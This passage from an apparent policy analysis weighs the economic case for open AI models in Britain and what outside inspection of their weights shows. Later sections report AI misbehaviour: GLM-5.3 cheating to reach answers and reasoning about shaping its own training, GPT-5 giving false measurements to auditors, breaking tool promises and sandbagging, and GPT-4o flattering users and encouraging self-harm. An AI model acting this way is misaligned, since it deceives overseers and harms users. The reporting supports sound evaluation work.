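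The other is for public R&D and comes from Frontier Economics' *Returns to Public R&D* (2024), which defines public R&D as work that the public sector both pays for and carries out. It found a return of up to 40% after six years but warned that the estimate might be too high. That figure does not apply to private firms claiming a tax credit.

Comparing one year's gain of £71 million with a cost of £69 million also understates the credit's value, because research produces benefits for years. DSIT assumes that the benefits start after two years, and that the firm's own share then fades by 15% a year and the spillover by 5%. On those assumptions, and at the Treasury's usual discount rate of 3.5%, each £1 of business R&D is worth about £3.30 in today's money. The extra £177 million of R&D would be worth nearly £590 million, or about £410 million more than it cost. Dividing that net gain by the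 £87 million the government pays gives a return of almost 5:1. With the weak response that HMRC found among small firms, the return would be between 1.3:1 and 2.6:1. All these estimates are generous, because they assume that the research displaces no other useful investment and that all of the benefit stays in Britain.

Public First uses a different method to claim a return of at least 20:1. It compares the estimated cost of fine-tuning models for British uses and installing them in firms with the productivity gains from its main economic model. The return therefore depends on the same doubtful comparison as the £40 billion figure. It also depends on how many uses each model can serve, which Public First says is its largest source of uncertainty. Most importantly, Public First does not explain how many of these models would exist without the credit.

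A return of 20:1 on £69 million is about £1.4 billion. If all of that came from £177 million of extra research, each £1 of research would have to produce nearly £8 of benefit, more than twice what DSIT's figures imply for business R&D in general. Open release might increase spillovers that much, but Public First has not shown that it does.

### The other costed recommendations

Public First also put figures on several other measures.

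| Measure | Public cost | Claimed gain | Source of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund to help firms adopt open-source AI | £100m | Over £1.1bn | Earlier adoption and new tools |
| British training datasets | Low | Up to £1.5bn by 2035 | Meeting a tenth of data-intensive AI needs in three sectors |
| Clearer data protection rules | Low | £250m a year by 2035 | A 10% rise in firms' confidence in using data |
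| Priority on public computers | Low | £50m | More data centre building and use |
| National research institute | No sum given | Up to £50m | The work of 100 researchers |

The estimate for the adoption fund combines an evaluation of Made Smarter, an existing scheme that helps firms adopt new technology, with DSIT's finding that £1 of public R&D brings £8 in net benefits. Public First raised the return on adoption support by 25% and the return on new tools by 50% because it expects open source to have lower licensing costs and larger spillovers. It gives no source for either increase, so the estimate cannot be evidence that open source brings larger gains. Public First did reduce the estimate to account for firms that would have adopted AI anyway and for gains taken from competitors.

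DSIT also says that its £8 figure holds only for a large and varied portfolio that represents all civil public R&D. The government does not use the figure to estimate the return on individual programmes, "especially in business cases", but Public First did.

The £50 million from priority computing mostly measures economic activity. Building and running data centres uses workers and electricity that other industries could use, which makes much of this spending a cost of providing AI rather than a benefit from it. Giving open-source developers priority on a public computer also makes other users wait longer.

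The proposal for training datasets has a better economic basis, because many firms can use the same data and foreign companies have little reason to collect British material. But firms could also use the data to customise closed models where the terms allow, so the proposal is not strictly an argument for open models.

With one year of the tax credit at 20:1, the claimed gains from all these measures total about £4.3 billion. This is only a rough guide because it mixes yearly gains with one-off ones. But it is about a tenth of Public First's headline figure of £40 billion, which suggests that even Public First does not expect these policies to produce most of that amount.

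### Three valuations of open-source software

In 2024, Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou produced the best-known valuation of open-source software. They valued it at $4.15 billion on the supply side and $8.8 trillion on the demand side, more than 2,000 times as much. According to the Open Logistics Foundation, the supply-side figure is the cost of recreating the most widely used open-source programs once, while the demand-side figure is what all the firms that use them would spend if they had to buy or develop the software themselves.

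If 10,000 firms use a free program that cost $1 million to write, its supply-side value is $1 million. Its demand-side value is $10 billion, the total they would spend if each firm had to write its own. But without the free version, some company would probably write the program once and sell it to all of them for much less in total. The demand-side figure therefore shows how widely firms use open-source software but exaggerates what they would lose without it. It is also uncertain, ranging from $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion, according to the irvingwb blog post *The supply and demand side economic value of open source software* (2024).

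American officials value open-source software by what it costs to produce. The Survey of Current Business, a US government journal, estimates American investment in it at $37.8 billion in 2019. The software's benefit to users may have been far larger or smaller than that.

The £46.5 billion figure for Britain comes from OpenUK's *Open Source Software contributed an estimated £46.5bn to UK business in 2020* (2021). OpenUK calls only £15.7 billion of it a direct contribution to the economy. The other two-thirds is the "potential monetary value" of collaboration (£11.3 billion), skills (£10 billion) and high-quality code (£9.5 billion). The Tony Blair Institute, in its case for a national open-source AI lab, later quoted the total as "direct and indirect economic value" and compared it with the output of the British aerospace industry. It would have been fairer to compare only the direct contribution.

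OpenUK had reached a similar total earlier in 2021 by another method. It scaled a European Commission estimate for the EU by the number of British people who contribute code, which gave up to £43 billion, according to TechRadar's *Open source software is more important to the UK than ever*. But the number of contributors is a poor guide to the benefit, because a country can benefit from open-source software without writing it.

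The European estimate also depends heavily on which costs are counted. OpenForum Europe's *The Impact of Open Source on the EU Economy* (2022) estimates that EU contributors put in about €1 billion worth of work in 2018, and that the benefits were a little over ten times that cost. Including the contributors' hardware and other capital reduced the ratio to just over 4:1.

The Tony Blair Institute also says that long-run GDP in the average economy would be 2.2% lower if everyone stopped contributing to open source. The figure comes from a study of 32 countries between 2000 and 2018 that compared their GDP with the code they contributed to GitHub. A country's GDP was about 0.049% higher when the rest of the world contributed 1% more, but about 0.027% lower when the country itself contributed 1% more, because it paid for work that others could use for free.

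To estimate what would happen without any open-source software, the researchers multiplied both results by 100 and subtracted one from the other, giving 4.9% minus 2.7%, or 2.2%. But the effect of a 1% change is a poor guide to a world with no open-source software. The equation uses logarithms, so it is undefined when the amount of open-source software is zero. The result also varied with the countries they included, and was 0.8% for EU members alone.

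The 2.2% can't be used to estimate what Britain would get from paying for more open-source work, because it combines the effect of foreign code with the effect of a country's own contributions. Britain benefits from foreign code whatever its government does. A subsidy would increase British contributions, and the study found a negative effect for a country's own contributions. CIRCLE (2023), a Swedish research centre, says in its summary of the study that smaller economies lose more because they keep less of the benefit at home. In the largest economies, the effect was positive. Britain is fairly large and does a lot of research, so its loss is probably smaller than average, and it may even gain.

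This finding also suggests funding projects tailored to British needs. A general tool helps Britain's competitors as much as Britain, but a model fine-tuned for NHS paperwork is of little use abroad, so more of its benefit stays in the country.

### Why software values don't carry over to models

Even if we knew exactly what open-source software was worth, we could not infer the value of open models from it. A program costs almost nothing to copy and is usually cheap to run, but users of a free model still have to pay for expensive computing. They save only what a closed model's owner would have charged above that cost.

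Models also go out of date quickly, whereas a good software library can last for decades. The Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026) argues that countries often waste money by building their own open models from scratch, because these soon fall behind. The owner of a fine-tuned model may likewise have to repeat the fine-tuning on a newer base model every year or so, although the training data will still be useful.

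Open-source software also improves when users send corrections back, and everyone gets them in the next version. A firm that fine-tunes Qwen can publish its own version, but Alibaba cannot simply merge thousands of such versions into a better Qwen. The spillover from each user's work is therefore likely to be smaller than for open-source software.

Open models are unusually adaptable, which gives them one advantage over ordinary software. The tutoring company TLC LIVE fine-tuned a Llama model on 550,000 minutes of British teachers' explanations, and sells the result for £10 a month per student. A small firm could hardly have built this from scratch. But TLC LIVE earns back some of what it spent by charging for the tutor, so the spillover argument gives little reason to subsidise its work. The case for subsidy is stronger for firms that publish their adapted models for others to use, but far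 fewer firms have a reason to do so.

Independent estimates of what open models are worth are scarce. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found few studies of the economic effects of advanced open-weight models, and Meta commissioned another prominent study, the Linux Foundation's *Open Source AI is Transforming the Economy* (2025). In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) estimated that users worldwide could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by switching from closed models to better and cheaper open ones. Nagle works for the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software, but neither author works for a company that develops models.

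Their estimate is for the whole world and covers savings that users had not made. It leaves out fine-tuning and spillovers, which they say may be worth even more but which nobody has yet measured. Most of Public First's proposals would use public money to increase those benefits.

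## Surveys and usage data on who uses open models

Public First assumed in its £40 billion estimate that large numbers of British firms will adopt open models. It also polled 541 senior decision-makers, all directors or above, online between 27 November and 8 December 2025, and about a third said their business had adopted an open-source AI tool. Among small and medium-sized firms, 15% had built on somebody else's open tool, compared with 28% of large firms.

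### What holds firms back

Most of the firms used AI in some form, but often only for simple tasks. Only 27% expected to build it into their core work within two or three years, and 22% did not expect to use it at all. Among small and medium-sized firms, 18% expected to build it into their core work and 29% did not expect to use it at all.

Lack of skills was one barrier to adopting open tools. Of the firms that had adopted them, 61% had to adjust them first, for example by fine-tuning them or connecting them to existing systems. Large firms are more likely to employ people who can do this.

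In the poll, 30% of firms said worries about data security or privacy put them off using more generative AI. Running an open model in-house can ease that worry, but the firm may take on more legal duties. Public First says that, under current guidance, a firm that downloads a model and fine-tunes it on its own machines is more likely to count as a "controller", the organisation legally responsible for how personal data is used. A controller has to document its compliance and deal with requests from people whose data it holds.

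Running a model for many users is also hard. The car manufacturer that preferred open models for sensitive data told Public First that a system can work perfectly for a few people in a laboratory and then fail with millions. The supplier of a closed service handles much of this problem. "With open-source AI, that burden sits with you," the manufacturer's representative said. A large telecoms company liked being able to start from an existing model and change it. But because it runs national infrastructure, it needs strong guardrails on any model, open or closed, which limits how quickly it can use either.

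The poll is also relevant to Public First's proposed 10% tax credit, which would pay firms to publish what they build. Only 16% of firms had built an AI tool for their own industry. One in five would definitely consider publishing one, and 28% probably or definitely would not. Their main worries were security and misuse, which the credit would not reduce.

### How the questions and sponsors affect the answers

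The poll asked about open-source AI "tools", which could include ordinary software as well as models. A director may also not know which model a product uses. For example, customers of TLC LIVE's tutor are using Meta's Llama, but few would say so in a survey. The true share of firms using open models could therefore be higher or lower than a third. Even a random sample of 541 would have a margin of error of about four percentage points.

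Public First weighted the answers by how many people work in each type of business. This is sensible for estimating effects on the economy, but it gives large firms much more influence than counting each firm equally would. Small and medium-sized firms employ roughly 60% of private-sector workers, so the weighted share of firms building on open tools would be about 20%. But they make up more than 99% of British businesses, so counting firms equally would give a figure close to 15%.

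The most striking result depends on wording. Public First's summary says that over three-quarters of businesses would adopt an open-source tool made for their industry if one were available. Later, the report says that 76% would be "more likely" to adopt one if there were more products and clearer guidance. Both statements appear to be based on the same answers. A firm that thinks its chance of adopting a tool would rise from 5% to 10% can say it is more likely to adopt one, even though it probably still won't.

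Another question asked firms to name the main benefits of an AI tool "you have full control over" compared with using only off-the-shelf commercial tools. This wording suggests one benefit, control, and does not mention the cost of running the tool. Meta, which paid for the poll, had an interest in finding unmet demand. Public First did publish the car manufacturer's complaint, which is more convincing because it did not help Meta.

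OpenUK is running a survey to help model the economic value of open source. The survey takes 30 minutes and is open to anyone, including students and people without jobs. People who like open source are the most likely to take part, so the results will be weak evidence about the average British firm. OpenUK also has ties to Meta, which it partnered with for the launch of Llama 2.

Counts of developers also depend on what people choose to count, though they seem more objective. Public First found about 13,000 British contributors to open-source generative AI projects on GitHub, against 80,000 in the United States and 30,000 in India, and put Britain behind Germany and Japan. OpenUK counted AI projects with at least 1,000 GitHub stars and found 161 in Britain, 1,131 in the United States and 685 in China. By that count, Britain had overtaken Germany. Public First was arguing that Britain is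 falling behind, while OpenUK was arguing that it has strengths worth backing.

Britain has about 190 contributors per million people, fewer than the United States, with about 230, but far more than India, with about 20. None of these counts measures how much British businesses use open models, because a developer in Leeds may work for an American company, and a British firm can use open models without contributing to any project.

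### What buyers pay for

In a foreword to the Public First report, Meta's Chris Yiu says people have downloaded Llama hundreds of millions of times. Downloads are a poor measure of use. One company's software may download the same model every time it starts a new server, while a hosting company may download a model once and run it for thousands of customers.

Paid usage is more informative. Nagle and Yue studied OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to hundreds of open and closed models through one connection. OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the world market. Suppliers charge by the token, a piece of text about three-quarters of a word long. Between May and September 2025, open models processed about 21% of the tokens on OpenRouter but earned 4% of the revenue. In one week of September, Anthropic's models brought in $2.7 million, while those of DeepSeek, the most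 successful open developer, brought in $76,000.

Open models earned so little partly because they were cheap. That summer they averaged $0.23 per million tokens, compared with $1.86 for closed models. On OpenRouter, 16 companies offered DeepSeek's V3 and had to compete on price, while only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5.

Many customers paid more for models that did worse on tests. An open Qwen model answered 75% of a set of very hard science questions correctly and cost $0.18 per million tokens. GPT-4.1 answered 67% correctly and cost $2.00, yet it was used far more. On OpenRouter in July 2025, open models were used 63% to 88% less than closed models with similar prices and scores, although this difference was not statistically significant in some versions of the calculation.

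To estimate the savings customers missed, Nagle and Yue identified, for each week, the closed models that cost more and scored lower on tests than an open model. They calculated that if all customers of those closed models had switched, spending on OpenRouter would have fallen by about 71%. Applying that percentage to a world market of $35.1 billion gives the $24.8 billion a year they reported. Other estimates of the market's size and of the best replacement model give savings from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

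They also estimated that, without open models, the people using them would have spent only $350 million to $1.23 billion more if they had moved to the cheapest closed model of similar quality. Britain produces a little over 3% of world output. If it accounts for a similar share of AI use, open models were already saving British users roughly $12 million to $40 million a year, and could have saved them about $800 million. Users could have saved some of that $800 million without open models by switching to newer closed models, which were often cheaper and better than the ones they were using.

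Nagle and Yue list several reasons why people might still pay for closed models:

- tests may miss qualities that matter at work, such as reliability and safety;
- a firm may have spent months adapting its instructions to one model;
- a large supplier can be held legally responsible when something goes wrong;
- managers may not have noticed a newer model, or may think a famous brand is safer for their careers;
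- some buyers wrongly believe that using an open model exposes their data to competitors, or have security concerns about Chinese models.

The data cannot show which of these matter most. If managers have not noticed better models, government guidance could help a lot and would cost little. If closed models really are more reliable, most of the $24.8 billion is not a real saving, because customers were getting that reliability for their money.

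Open models' share of usage on OpenRouter has since grown a lot. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, a 2026 blog post by a venture investor, puts it at 69.1% of the tokens it could classify as open or closed. If the price gap were the same as in 2025, those tokens would still account for only about a quarter of the revenue. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models more easily than most. The data would not include, for example, a bank with a yearly OpenAI contract or a hospital that runs Llama on its own servers.

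Some open models are still extremely cheap, but the best one, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, has lost much of its price advantage. The AI Security Institute's (AISI) *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that a long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the same as OpenAI charges for GPT-6.1 Sol and half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. Customers who compare only prices per token would underestimate Kimi's cost, because it also produces more tokens. It generated 150 million output tokens on one set of tests, compared with 87 million for the typical model, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

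### How far open models trail closed ones

The usual way to measure how far open models trail closed ones is to take an open model's test score and find when a closed model first reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index that combines many tests on one scale. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

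The gap was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. It then grew by a day every day, and will keep growing until someone publishes a better open model. Averages over several months are therefore more reliable than the gap on any one date. *Open-weight models*, the research organisation Epoch AI's list of its own measurements, gives an average gap of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

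The choice of tests makes an even larger difference. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), which publishes a widely used index of model ability, changed its tests so that 60% of the index relied on questions or answers that it keeps private. The gap between the best open and closed models grew from 3 points to 12. Kimi and Claude Fable 5.1 were level on Raschka's scale, but on one of the new tests, a set of 1,000 difficult academic questions, Fable scored 60% and Kimi 37%.

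*How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found the same pattern in 17 tests. Open models were 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Developers can train a model on public questions, sometimes by accident, so it may do better on them than on new work of the same kind. The private results are a better guide for a business, since its own documents will also be new to the model. Only part of the 12-point gap comes from privacy, though, because Artificial Analysis added harder kinds of task at the same time.

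One model, GLM-5.2, illustrates the effect of the tests. Z.ai released it in June 2026, and several groups compared it with earlier closed models. AISI gave it 70 short cybersecurity tasks and a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, measured its general ability and its cyber skills. The online tracker *How far behind is open-source AI?* used an older version of the Artificial Analysis index.

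| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model it matched | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Older general index (*How far behind is open-source AI?*) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Cyber skills (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| General ability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Simulated network attack (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |

The longest gap is on the simulated attack, where the model has to plan and carry out many steps. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer such simulations. But companies increasingly want AI to do long, multi-step tasks.

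Small differences in score can also change the estimated gap by months. In the data behind the May average, Epoch AI gave the open model GLM-5.1 a score of 149.9, which GPT-5 had reached eight months earlier. Kimi K2.6 came out two weeks after GLM-5.1 and scored 151.6, a level that GPT-5 had never reached and Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. A difference of less than two points changed the gap by about three months, even though Epoch's uncertainty range for each score spans about ten points.

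The best open models appear to trail the best closed models by three to ten months, depending on the task. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had put the gap at around four to eight months, according to the trade association techUK. On cyber skills, AISI found a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, which narrowed to between 4 and 7 months in mid-2026. Epoch measured 6 to 7 months in October. All these figures compare publicly available models, and leading companies have stronger ones that they have not released.

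How much the gap matters depends on the task. A firm that uses a model to sort invoices gains nothing from a better one once the model is good enough. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as bringing enormous savings once they can do a given task, while the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. Its post *My bets on open models, mid-2026* predicts that open models will gain most in repetitive automation. Open models therefore suit much of the office work in Public First's estimate, but not firms whose advantage depends on having the best model available.

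### What running a model would cost a British firm

Suppose an insurer wants a model to turn 5,000-token claims documents into 500-token summaries. At Willison's prices for GPT-6.1 Sol, each summary costs 1.5 cents, or about 1.1p if a dollar is worth 75p.

The insurer could instead run an open model such as Amazon's Ergo on rented machines. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion weights, which take up 550 gigabytes even at half a byte each, so the insurer needs a server with eight expensive data-centre chips. If each chip costs £2.50 an hour, a server that is always on costs £175,200 a year. The other assumptions are that an engineer costs £100,000 a year, including tax and pension contributions, and that three servers can handle the larger volume. Real quotes will differ, and a firm would need to use its own.

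| Yearly cost | 200,000 documents | 100 million documents |
|---|---|---|
| Closed service | £2,250 | £1,125,000 |
| Open model: servers | £175,200 (one) | £525,600 (three) |
| Open model: engineers | £50,000 (half of one person's time) | £200,000 (two people) |
| Open model: total | £225,200 | £725,600 |

At the smaller volume, running the open model costs 100 times as much as the closed service. At the larger volume, it saves about £400,000 a year. With one server and half an engineer, the two options cost the same at about 20 million documents. The saving at the larger volume would disappear if OpenAI cut its price by 36%, or if the insurer needed six servers to cope with busy periods. It would be much larger if the alternative were Claude Opus 5.5, which costs twice as much as GPT-6.1 Sol.

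A smaller model would need much less hardware. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. But someone would still have to maintain the machine, and one day of an engineer's time each fortnight would alone cost about £12,000 a year, more than five times the closed service's bill at the smaller volume.

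Public First expects small businesses to benefit particularly from open models. If they do, they are more likely to gain by buying products from firms like TLC LIVE, which spread the cost of the engineers over many customers. They will rarely gain by running large models themselves to save money. A small firm could also pay a hosting company to run an open model for it, and a cheap one like DeepSeek V4-Pro might cost much less than GPT-6.1 Sol. But the firm would save at most £2,250 a year on 200,000 documents, and it would again be sending those documents to an outside company.

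## What outside researchers have found by inspecting open models

Few British firms will save money by running a large open model themselves, but they would still benefit if outside inspection made the models they use safer. That requires outsiders to find faults they could not have found through a closed service, and somebody to fix them. Research from 2025 and 2026 provides good evidence for the first condition. The argument is weaker on repairs, because nobody can send a fix to the copies already in use.

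### What researchers can do with the weights

A language model contains layers of computing units called neurons. For each token of text, a neuron computes a number, called its activation, which later layers use. Customers of a closed service see only the model's answer, but someone who runs an open model on their own machine can record every activation.

To find out what one neuron does, a researcher runs thousands of passages through the model and picks out those that activate the neuron most. If nearly all of them mention Colorado, the researcher guesses that the neuron detects Colorado and checks the guess on new passages. A neuron can react to a subject without affecting the model's predictions, so the researcher then sets its activation to zero and measures whether the model gets worse at predicting text about Colorado.

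A second researcher can also use the weights to repeat the test on exactly the same model. With a closed service, a different result could mean that the first researcher was wrong or that the owner has changed the model.

Finally, researchers can retrain a copy of an open model and see what changes inside it. They might fine-tune it on code full of security holes and compare its neurons before and after. With the fine-tuning that closed services sell, they could see only how the model's answers changed.

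### What the weights leave out

Nobody can tell from a model's weights what text it learned from, what the developer removed from that text, or how earlier versions behaved during training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), which has four co-authors from AISI, describes conflicting results from filtering training data. Some teams filtered out dangerous biology and found that the model then knew much less about it, but another team found filtering ineffective with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss. The difference is hard to explain because developers often do not publish how much data they removed or how much computing they used to remove it.

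Z.ai described its training software at length in *GLM-5* (2026), but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists the data specific to the later GLM-5.3 as undisclosed. Outsiders can measure what GLM-5.3 does, but without that data they can't trace odd behaviour back to the text or training task that caused it.

Outside researchers also have to take the developer's own tests largely on trust. Z.ai explains in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that it removed some of a programming benchmark's anti-cheating checks because they could reject valid solutions, and had a language model inspect the solutions instead. The change may have been reasonable, but nobody can confirm that from the weights.

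Outsiders can run their own tests, though. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found that GLM-5.3 broke instructions and cheated to reach correct answers, according to Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026).

### Reading the neurons of open models

John McDermid told the Lords in 2023 that he could learn nothing from looking at two billion weights. Researchers have since become much better at learning from them. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata, reports an audit of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B that treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and the auditors did not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata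 calls the new figures preliminary, and they depend on how one distinguishes one job from two.

Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that sells tools for studying models. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed up on a newer Qwen model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. When they set the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%, so its predictions on any given text depend mostly on a small share of the neurons. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of what neurons do, and another model used these to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire. The test was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text, and a passage about Colorado, for example, is not hard to tell from a random one.

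Eighteen days later, somebody else had tested the claim on 23 open models, a check that outsiders could not have made on closed ones. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed each model the same 2.9% rise in error and measured how many neurons it needed. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model needed about 20 times as many neurons for each token as the smallest, so a researcher would have far more of them to follow.

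Some researchers who work with a closed developer also publish work on open models. Shone and Dunlap, who worked with Anthropic, took an example from Meta's Llama in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026). One Llama neuron adds the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated ideas at once in at most about 1% of cases.

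These studies improve the tools for finding faults, but none of them found a fault that somebody had to fix. The tools also may not work everywhere. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that outsiders don't know whether the tools apply to closed models whose designs are secret.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the second part of the Anthropic work, did expose a weakness in "unlearning", which developers sometimes use to remove dangerous knowledge by training a model until it fails questions on the subject. Shone and Dunlap looked inside published models that others had trained to forget facts about cyberattacks. With most of the methods, the knowledge appeared to be suppressed rather than removed. Someone who could only ask the models questions would have seen wrong answers and might have thought the method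 had worked. Developers can now choose better methods for their next models, but anyone already relying on one of these models has to hear about the result and replace the model.

### Insecure code from DeepSeek

In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike published a test of DeepSeek's R1. Its researchers ran the downloaded model, so they knew that any odd behaviour came from the weights rather than a filter in DeepSeek's app. They asked the model to write programs and varied the details about who would use them. Serious security flaws appeared in 19% of the programs when the request had no politically sensitive details, and in 27.2% when it mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet.

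CrowdStrike tried many such details and highlighted one of the largest differences, so some of the gap is probably due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for R1's refusals when a request mentioned Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. R1 refused to write the program in 45% of these cases, often after planning a complete answer in its reasoning. CrowdStrike suspected that training the model to follow Chinese political rules had caused side effects, but it could not check without the training data.

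R1 is also the best example of outsiders repairing an open model. In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity collected about 40,000 questions on some 300 subjects that China censors. It fine-tuned R1 to answer them and published the new version as R1 1776. Perplexity did not need DeepSeek's permission, and no outsider could do the same to a closed model. But the repair was aimed at censored answers, not the insecure code, which CrowdStrike reported only nine months later. People who had downloaded the original R1 kept the old behaviour unless they switched to the new version.

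Open weights let governments examine models without the developer's cooperation. AISI did not need an agreement with Z.ai to test GLM-5.2, for example. CAISI, its American counterpart, ran downloaded copies of DeepSeek's models in 2025 and reported that they repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. CAISI could have put the same questions to DeepSeek's own service, but a filter might have changed the answers and DeepSeek could have seen the test.

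*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September 2026 CAISI judged Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. CAISI is part of the US government, which wants American companies to win, and Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, a rival of Z.ai. British researchers don't have to trust either, because they can download the model and repeat the tests.

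### A habit that GLM-5.3 picked up in training

Apollo Research tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. While reading transcripts of routine tests, its researchers noticed GLM-5.3 thinking about how training might change it. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that the model sometimes reasoned, unprompted, that a bad action now could be rewarded and so become more common later. In the paper's examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developer wanted. But a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training, keep those goals and act on them afterwards.

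Supporters of open weights could easily overstate what this report shows. Højmark and Newman found the habit by reading what the model wrote, which they could also have done with a closed service that showed its full reasoning. They suspect that the habit grew during reinforcement learning, the stage when a developer rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. To check this, they would need records of that training, which the weights do not contain.

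OpenAI has such records for its own models and has reported similar reasoning in an internal model during reinforcement learning. Højmark and Newman urge any developer who finds this reasoning to disclose it publicly. If Z.ai trains the behaviour out of a later model, existing copies of GLM-5.3 will still have it.

### Many eyes and the PHP flaws

The programmer Eric Raymond wrote in the 1990s that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow," and Moez Draief of Mozilla.ai made much the same case to the Lords. Two flaws in PHP, a free programming language that runs about 70% of websites, tested this claim in October 2026. In one, if a web request used up PHP's memory allowance at exactly the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid. An attacker could use this to run programs on somebody else's server without logging in.

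Experts had long known that this part of PHP was risky. Calif's *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities* traces the first serious flaw involving the memory limit to 2004. In 2024, Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency paid for an outside audit of PHP. While fixing a problem the audit had uncovered, a developer saw the first signs of the new flaw.

Nobody had yet worked out a practical attack, and every possible fix risked breaking other software. The security team decided by consensus and could not agree, so work stopped and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls this delay "a structural failure".

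In July 2026, the security firm Calif began auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme that uses AI to find flaws in open software. On 11 August it reported a working attack, and OpenAI reported the same underlying fault that day. PHP's developers released a fix 71 days later. The PHP Foundation says it could not have kept several people on the problem full time without its funding. The security team also had more reports to check because of AI. Between July and mid-October, it published 15 confirmed vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

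Users then had to install the fix before attackers reached them. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempted attacks to 17 October, four days before the fix was released. Calif accidentally published a video that gave away details, and another company sent out the fix early, so attackers could study the fix while most users were still waiting for it. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions too old to receive the fix. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of all vulnerable systems might never get it.

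By 26 October, a laboratory in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 attempted attacks from over 600 addresses. Some had worked on decoy servers, which a researcher had set up to be easy targets. But nobody had publicly reported a successful attack on a real system, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

Anyone could have read PHP's code during all those years. Outsiders found a working attack once a company organised an audit and gave them good AI tools, and the fix arrived once there were paid staff to write it. So ministers who want better scrutiny of open software would probably get more from funding audits and maintenance than from favouring openness in general.

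Faults in models are harder to fix than faults in PHP. No one can point to the faulty line in a file of weights, so the developer usually has to retrain the model, and each user has to test the new version before relying on it. Casper and colleagues add that researchers struggle to track where open models have spread, so users are hard to warn. People may therefore go on using a faulty model after researchers have exposed its faults. Adriano Koshiyama told the Lords that this had happened with facial-recognition software.

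### Testing closed models by agreement

Outsiders also find faults in closed models. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI protected everyone who used the service by restoring the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month and that OpenAI could not have withdrawn.

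Some testers have agreements that give them access to models before release. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*, from Apollo Research, describes GPT-5 giving false measurements to auditors and breaking explicit promises not to use forbidden tools. GPT-5 also deliberately underperformed in tests to keep abilities it needed for a long-term goal. It deceived less often than OpenAI's earlier model o3. OpenAI said in September 2025 that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. CAISI had found two security holes in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day.

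These agreements depend on the developer's goodwill and on politics. AISI lost access to American models in June 2026, but no government could have taken away weights that AISI had already downloaded.

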